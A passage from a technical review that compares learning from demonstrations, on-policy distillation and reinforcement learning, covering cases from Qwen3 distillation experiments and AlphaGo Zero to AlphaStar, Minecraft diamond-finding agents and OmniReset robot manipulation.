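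Their remedy is to show the teacher a correct solution and, separately, a wrong one, with both labelled as correct. Subtracting one set of scores from the other removes much of the change in style that the two have in common:

score = ln P(token, given the correct solution) − ln P(token, given the wrong solution)

The answer check still determines whether training makes the student's response more or less likely, and the score adjusts how much each token counts. Pan and colleagues report that the method beat both GRPO and earlier forms of self-distillation on mathematics and logic puzzles, and that it did so without shortening the student's answers.

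### Retaining old skills and transferring new ones

A common argument for reinforcement learning is that it preserves a model's earlier abilities better than fine-tuning on demonstrations does. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier research that supports this, and its own experiment shows how much fine-tuning can damage those abilities. The lab trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, then tested the model's knowledge of the documents and its ability to follow instructions.

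| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The teacher in the last row was the original model, so restoring the lost skill required no new expert. The same effect that erased the gains in Li and colleagues' experiment was useful here. A student can lose a skill that its teacher lacks, even when it practises on its own answers.

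Fine-tuning can harm a model even when the demonstrations contain nothing new. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on answers the model had generated itself and found that every practical learning rate made it worse at following instructions. The answers match the model's behaviour on average, but each batch differs slightly from that average, so training on it changes the model. The remaining answers then come from an earlier version of the model.

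Reinforcement learning doesn't fully preserve old skills either. Qwen3-32B scored 83.8 on AIME 2024 after its reasoning training. Fine-tuning on broader tasks then lowered the score to 81.9, and reinforcement learning on general tasks lowered it to 81.4. Its LiveCodeBench score fell by 1.2 points after the fine-tuning and by another 1.5 after the reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues suspect that the wider range of tasks caused these small losses. The fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used different data, so the results don't show which method better preserves old skills.

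These comparisons don't support the common claim that reinforcement learning generalises better to new kinds of problem. The Qwen3 experiment used only mathematics and programming for training, so its science test, GPQA Diamond, roughly measures transfer. Reinforcement learning added 5.7 points on that test and on-policy distillation added 7.7. Distillation also gained more on mathematics, and the ratio of science gains to mathematics gains was about the same for both methods. In DeepSeek's comparison, the copy fine-tuned on R1's answers was 7 points ahead on the same test, but those answers covered a wide range of subjects, so much of the lead may not be transfer. A proper test would train models with each method to the same score on the training task, then compare them on a task neither was trained on.

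### Combining a teacher with checked answers

A checked answer shows whether the student succeeded, and a teacher's scores suggest where it went wrong, so several groups in 2026 tried to use both. Simply adding the two training signals gains little. In one of Lin and colleagues' experiments, on-policy distillation alone averaged 47.8 over six mathematics tests, and with GRPO added, it averaged 47.7.

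The trouble is that the two signals often disagree. In a right answer, the teacher may give a token a lower probability than the student did, and distillation then discourages a step that worked. In a wrong answer, it may encourage a step that led to the mistake. About half of all tokens had such a conflict throughout training. Lin and colleagues' method, OPDVR, ignores them:

- In a right answer, it reinforces only tokens that the teacher considers more likely than the student does.
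- In a wrong answer, it discourages only tokens that the student considers more likely than the teacher does.

The answer check determines the direction of each change, and the teacher determines its size. This method raised the average from 47.8 to 49.1. When Lin and colleagues kept only the conflicting tokens, the average fell to 44.6, which suggests that the conflicts matter. This reversed version still did better than the untrained student, which averaged 42.0.

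A version that compares answers within a group, as GRPO does, allows a direct comparison with reinforcement learning on the same questions:

| Model | Average over six mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 42.0 |
| GRPO | 44.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 48.4 |
| Teacher and checked answers combined | 49.4 |
| Teacher | 50.4 |

The combination recovered most of the gap between student and teacher. But the teacher was the same 4-billion-parameter model after GRPO on a different set of questions, so reinforcement learning had already reached a higher average than any of the methods that learned from the teacher. The saving again depends on search that had already been done, in this case while training the teacher.

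In principle, rewards based on checked answers should let a student outperform its teacher, since they can reinforce solutions to which the teacher assigns low probability. There is little evidence of this so far. The combined method beat its teacher by 2.7 points on AIME 2025, but so did plain distillation. With a smaller student and a larger teacher, OPDVR raised the student's average score from 17.3 to 22.8, still below the teacher's 30.9.

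In *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026) adjust how far to trust the teacher on each question. The student writes several answers, and the researchers calculate the correlation between the teacher's preference for each answer and whether it was right. If the teacher prefers the right answers, training pushes the student further in the teacher's direction, even beyond the teacher's own behaviour, but if it prefers the wrong ones, training weakens or reverses that extra push. They report higher final scores and faster learning than with ordinary on-policy distillation in two teacher-student pairings. They also found that reinforcement learning on checked answers alone needed far more gradient steps to reach comparable accuracy.

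## Where demonstrations save little or hold the learner back

Language models trained by distillation have seldom outperformed their teachers. In the board game Go, however, a program trained without human demonstrations overtook programs that had started by copying strong players. Whether this shows that demonstrations are unnecessary, as people often claim, depends on what the program had in their place.

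### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes its training. A policy network first spent three weeks learning to imitate human play from 29.4 million positions in 160,000 online games. It then played against earlier versions of itself for a day, after which it beat the version trained only on human games more than 80% of the time. Finally, a second network spent a week learning to predict the winner from any position.

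The human games were of little use for this last stage. All the positions in a game share one result, so the 29.4 million positions contained only 160,000 results, and the network memorised them. Its squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then had AlphaGo play more than 30 million games against itself and trained the network on one position from each, which reduced the error on new positions to 0.234. Even with human demonstrations, the program needed over 31 million practice games in total.

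In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained two versions of AlphaGo Zero from random play, using no human games. The second version had a larger network. Strength in the table is an Elo rating, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Human positions | Games against itself | Training time | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
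| AlphaGo, 2015 version | 29.4 million | Over 31 million | About four weeks, plus the time to generate games | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller | None | 4.9 million | 3 days | Beat the 2016 AlphaGo (3,739) by 100 games to 0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger | None | 29 million | 40 days | 5,185 |

Before each move, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. Each simulation follows the moves with the highest value of

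Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average predicted result after move a so far, P is the probability the network gives to the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore starts with moves the network likes and shifts towards moves that turn out well. The moves it ends up favouring are usually much better than the network's first choice. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, the network then trains to reduce

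(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is the actual result, v the predicted result, π(a) the search's probability for each move and p(a) the network's. The second term is behaviour cloning with the program's own search as the expert, much as in EfficientZero V2. As in DAgger, this expert supplies the right action in positions the learner has reached, and it gets stronger as the network does.

Self-play also makes the sparse reward informative. When a program plays itself, every game has a winner and each side has a roughly even chance, so the result carries close to one bit of information from the first game onwards. A beginner who plays only champions, by contrast, loses every game and learns nothing from the results.

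The simulator let the search look ahead exactly, using the rules of Go to work out the position after each imagined move and to score finished games. At about 150 moves a game, 4.9 million games contain some 740 million moves, but with 1,600 simulations per move the search looked at up to 1.2 trillion positions. How sample-efficient AlphaGo Zero looks depends on whether one counts moves played or positions searched. DeepMind's later program MuZero reached comparable strength using a learned model for its search, so the search doesn't need exact rules, although MuZero still trained by playing the real game.

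### Did human games hold AlphaGo back?

Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo Zero that the program is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Its 100–0 result against the 2016 AlphaGo is weak evidence for this, because the two programs also had different networks. In Silver and colleagues' tests, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. The larger AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points ahead of the 2016 AlphaGo, so better networks could account for most of the lead.

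In a second test, the researchers trained a network of the same design on human games and compared it with AlphaGo Zero during the three-day run. The human-trained player was better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours, or about 1.6 million games if it played at a steady rate. If the human collection was the same 160,000 games as before, each human game saved at most about ten games of self-play. The human-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves, even though it was the weaker player. The comparison shows that cloning alone limits how strong a player can become, but not that starting from a clone and then practising is worse than starting from nothing.

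AlphaGo Master comes closer to testing that. It had the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it lost to the larger version of AlphaGo Zero by 11 games to 89. However, it also used hand-designed inputs and fast simulated playouts, so the human games may not explain the loss. A clean test would start AlphaGo Zero from the human-trained network and change nothing else.

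People could have taught AlphaGo Zero at least one concept quickly, the "ladder," which is a sequence of captures that can run across the whole board. Human beginners learn about ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training, after it had rediscovered much more advanced ideas.

### AlphaStar still needed human games

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players build bases and command armies in real time. As in Go, an agent can play itself and every game has a result. But a player chooses from about 10²⁶ possible actions at each decision, makes thousands of decisions per game, and can't see everything the opponent is doing. DeepMind's agent AlphaStar therefore chose its actions without a search like AlphaGo's.

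Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* why self-play isn't enough here. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will handle them badly and lose, so training discourages aircraft before the agent can learn to use them well. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of well-chosen actions needed to make the switch worthwhile.

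AlphaStar began by cloning 971,000 games by players in the top 22%. The clones ranked above 84% of human players. After 44 days of reinforcement learning, the final agents ranked above 99.8%. They trained in a league that initially contained only agents trained by supervised learning (DeepMind, 2019). Some opponents periodically returned to the cloned weights, which kept reintroducing play learned from humans.

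Vinyals and colleagues measured how much the human games helped in smaller experiments that used one map and 10 billion training steps. On their Elo scale, a player that never acts scores 0 and the built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418.

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Cloning, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the clone | 1,020 |
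| The same, with a penalty for departing from the clone | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following recorded strategies | 1,540 |

After 10 billion steps without human games, the agent had hardly learned to play and was worse than the easiest built-in opponent, though a much longer run might have done better. Starting from a clone of human play helped a lot, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points until the researchers also penalised departures from human play.

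### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft, a game of mining and building, allows a longer comparison because several groups have trained agents to find diamonds in it. To get one, a player has to collect wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, smelt the iron, make a better pickaxe and dig deep underground. This takes a skilled player about 20 minutes.

The MineRL competitions, which began in 2019, were designed to test sample efficiency. Entrants received several hundred hours of recorded human play and could use at most 8 million environment steps. At 20 steps a second, that is 111 hours of play, or about 440 attempts of 15 minutes. No entrant's agent found a diamond in the first competition. Other methods of the time succeeded in roughly one attempt in a thousand, so an agent at that level would probably have found none in 440 attempts.

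Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, used far more of both resources. They collected 70,000 hours of suitable Minecraft video from the internet, none of which recorded the players' key presses. To infer these, they paid people to play while recording their actions, then trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of this data, though about 100 hours would have worked nearly as well. The model uses both earlier and later frames, which makes inferring an action much easier than choosing one. It identified 90.6% of key presses correctly.

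A policy cloned from the labelled video could chop down trees but made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, against 5.44 for the paid players. Baker and colleagues then continued the cloning on videos of the early game and trained the policy by reinforcement learning, with rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. After 14 billion steps, or about 22 years of play, it found diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute attempts, compared with 15% for people with the same goal. An agent that began from random weights earned almost no reward.

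DreamerV3, which trains inside a learned world model, found diamonds in Minecraft without any human data. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every DreamerV3 agent trained on the game did so within 100 million steps.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned entirely from recordings. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it to predict how the game's video continues after each action. They then used the recordings to clone a policy and fit a reward model, and improved the policy by reinforcement learning on play that Dreamer 4 simulated. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds without practising in the game, and it used 100 times less data than Video PreTraining.

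| Agent | Human recordings | Environment steps | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First MineRL competition | Several hundred hours | At most 8 million | None |
| Video PreTraining | 70,000 hours of video, plus 1,962 hours with recorded actions | 14 billion | Almost 20% of ten-minute attempts |
| DreamerV3 | None | 100 million | Every trained agent found some |
| Dreamer 4 | 100 times less than Video PreTraining | None | Found in some attempts |

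DreamerV3 and Video PreTraining trained agents on different tasks, so the table does not show that demonstrations increased the practice needed by a factor of 140, from 100 million steps to 14 billion. Video PreTraining used an ordinary mouse and keyboard, so its agent had to hold the attack button for 60 consecutive steps to collect one log. An agent that pressed the button at random half the time would manage this about once in a billion billion (2⁶⁰) tries. DreamerV3 broke blocks faster than the normal game allows and had ready-made crafting commands, which removed much of this difficulty.

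The last column also mixes different measures. An agent counts as successful if it finds a single diamond in 100 million steps, which is about 4,000 attempts of 20 minutes, so it could be failing nearly every time. Video PreTraining also kept training towards a harder goal, the diamond pickaxe, which it made in 2.5% of attempts. The hours of human play aren't equivalent either, because the internet videos already existed, while researchers had to pay for the recordings with key presses.

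Comparisons within one study give the clearest evidence. Baker and colleagues' algorithm, using a mouse and keyboard, earned almost no reward without demonstrations but found diamonds with them. DreamerV3, a better algorithm with easier controls, found diamonds without demonstrations. None of these experiments ran DreamerV3 both with and without demonstrations on the same controls, so a saving ratio can't be calculated.

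### Flawed experts and lasting penalties

Pure imitation does not improve on the expert. Methods that add a reward, such as DQfD, can surpass the expert, but a penalty for departing from the expert's behavior can limit their improvement if it stays too strong.

The effect is easy to calculate for a single decision. With a KL penalty like the one in *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, weighted by λ, the learner's best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

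(expert's probability) × exp(reward / λ)

Suppose there are two ways to open a door. The good one earns a reward of 1 and the poor one earns 0, but the expert chooses the good one only 10% of the time.

| Weight of the penalty (λ) | Learner's probability of choosing the good way |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.3 | 76% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% |

If the penalty for departing from the expert's behaviour is heavy, the learner mostly keeps the expert's bad habit, however long it trains. If the expert never used the good method, no reward could make the learner use it. This is probably why demonstrations lowered the agent's score on Enduro in Ibarz and colleagues' test.

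Dropping the penalty too early can be just as harmful. When Baker and colleagues removed it in Minecraft, progress stalled after 100,000 attempts. The cloned policy had some latent skill at later stages, such as making a wooden pickaxe, but lost it while still learning to collect wood. The penalty preserves abilities until the agent gets far enough to be rewarded for them. A sensible schedule would therefore weaken the penalty once the agent can do the whole task, which may be long after it first improves.

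*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) presents DIIQN, a method that learns from recordings of states without actions and infers the missing actions from the agent's own practice. The agent keeps comparing its performance with the quality of the expert's guidance, and relies on its own experience when that guidance doesn't help. In the best case, DIIQN earned 130% more reward than DQN, which is now a weak baseline.

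They also tested a version for experts whose actions the learner can't perform. In a grid, for example, the expert might move only up, down, left and right, while the learner moves only diagonally. The learner can't copy any of the expert's steps, so the method looks for a longer route that rejoins the expert's path. It learned up to 64% faster than the baselines. The saving ratio is 2.8 if that means 64% fewer steps, or 1.6 if it means 64% more progress per step.

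A weaker expert can sometimes be more useful than a stronger one. In the original AlphaGo, the policy cloned from human games lost most of its games against the version improved by reinforcement learning, but it guided the search better. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

### Varied starting states in place of demonstrations

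Demonstrations sometimes help mainly by showing the learner useful situations to start from, as in the reverse curriculum of FlashRFCL. In those cases, a program might generate the situations without an expert. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) presents OmniReset, a system that does this for simulated robot arms.

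The user specifies an object to move, its goal position and the area in which the robot works. OmniReset then prepares four kinds of starting state:

- the gripper is somewhere in the work area and the object is on the table;
- the gripper is close to the object or touching it;
- the gripper is holding the object in the air;
- the object is at or near its goal, for example as a peg partly inside its hole.

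The program finds states near the goal by putting the object in its final position and knocking it loose with small random forces. Each attempt starts from a state drawn at random. The agent still learns the end of the task first, because at first it succeeds only there, and then it works backwards.

Yin and colleagues compared OmniReset with three methods that each had 100 successful demonstrations. One added an imitation term to reward-based training, another rewarded the agent for following a demonstration, and the third used demonstrated states as a curriculum. All three methods made some progress when the object always started in nearly the same place, but struggled when it could start anywhere in a wider area. OmniReset reached high success rates in both cases.

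This is good evidence that 100 demonstrations are a poor substitute for thousands of varied starting states. It is weaker evidence about whether demonstrations would help an agent that already has those states, since Yin and colleagues didn't test the combination and expect it to learn even faster. The method also reduces human effort more than it reduces practice. It needed a very large number of simulated robots training at once, and with fewer robots the agent learned only the end of the task. Its reward also includes hints for moving the gripper towards the object and the object towards its goal, so it isn't purely sparse.

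### When the expert sees more than the learner

OmniReset's trained agents use the exact position of every object, which a real robot doesn't have. Yin and colleagues therefore recorded 80,000 of the agents' attempts in simulation and used them to clone a second policy that uses only camera images. They compared this policy with one cloned from 100 demonstrations on the physical robot.

| Task | Expert with exact positions, simulation | Clone with cameras, simulation | Clone with cameras, physical robot | Clone of 100 real demonstrations, physical robot |
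|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 95% | 55% | 85% | 2% |
| Screw in a table leg | 94% | 44% | 56% | 2% |
| Insert a drawer | 90% | 84% | 15% | 2% |

The last two columns show that OmniReset still relies on imitation in its final stage, where it replaces the human expert with one trained by reinforcement learning. They compare 80,000 simulated recordings with 100 real ones, so they don't show that machine demonstrations are better than human ones.

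On the peg task in simulation, the clone succeeded 40 percentage points less often than its expert. Part of this gap may come from the difficulty of learning from images, and success was still rising as the researchers added recordings. But more recordings can't solve the problem that arises when the expert knows something the learner can't see. Suppose some latches turn left and others right, and the expert knows which is which, but the learner can't tell by looking. A perfect clone can only guess, and it fails half the time on its first try. The learner would do best to try one direction and, if the latch resists, try the other, but the expert never demonstrates this because it always turns the latch the correct way the first time.

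A learner that practises with a reward can discover the strategy for itself. An interactive expert could also show it how to recover from a wrong turn, but the expert's advice on the first turn would still depend on hidden information. It is safer to give extra information only to the value network, which predicts future reward and isn't needed after training. During training, AlphaStar's value network received information about the opponent's units that its policy did not. In a separate test, this raised the agent's average win rate from 22% to 82%.

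### The dependence on cheap simulation and a known reward

These successes may have little bearing on learning with physical robots. AlphaGo Zero played its first 4.9 million games in three days by running many at once. At about 0.4 seconds per move, they would have taken around nine years if played one after another. AlphaStar ran 16,000 games at a time for each agent in training. A physical robot can't speed up its practice this way, so even a small saving from demonstrations may be worthwhile.

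All these agents also had a reward that a program could calculate. A program can use the rules of Go to determine the winner, check a Minecraft player's inventory, and measure how far a peg is from its hole in OmniReset's simulator. On a task without such a reward, like scrambling an egg, an agent would need some other signal, such as preference labels, to outperform a flawed expert.

The reply is strong for tasks that are hard to simulate, but OmniReset weakens it for some others. Its peg policy succeeded 85% of the time on the physical robot without having practised on it. But the drawer policy fell from 84% in simulation to 15% on the robot, so success in simulation doesn't reliably carry over to the real task. The method also covers only tasks where a robot moves one rigid object to a known goal, and Yin and colleagues leave open whether it would work with two arms or a hand with many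 fingers.

Dreamer 4 avoided practice in the environment by learning both its simulator and its reward from recorded play. This approach could suit robots that can't practise safely. But the recordings came from people, who had to work out how to play the game first, so the agent still depended on human data.
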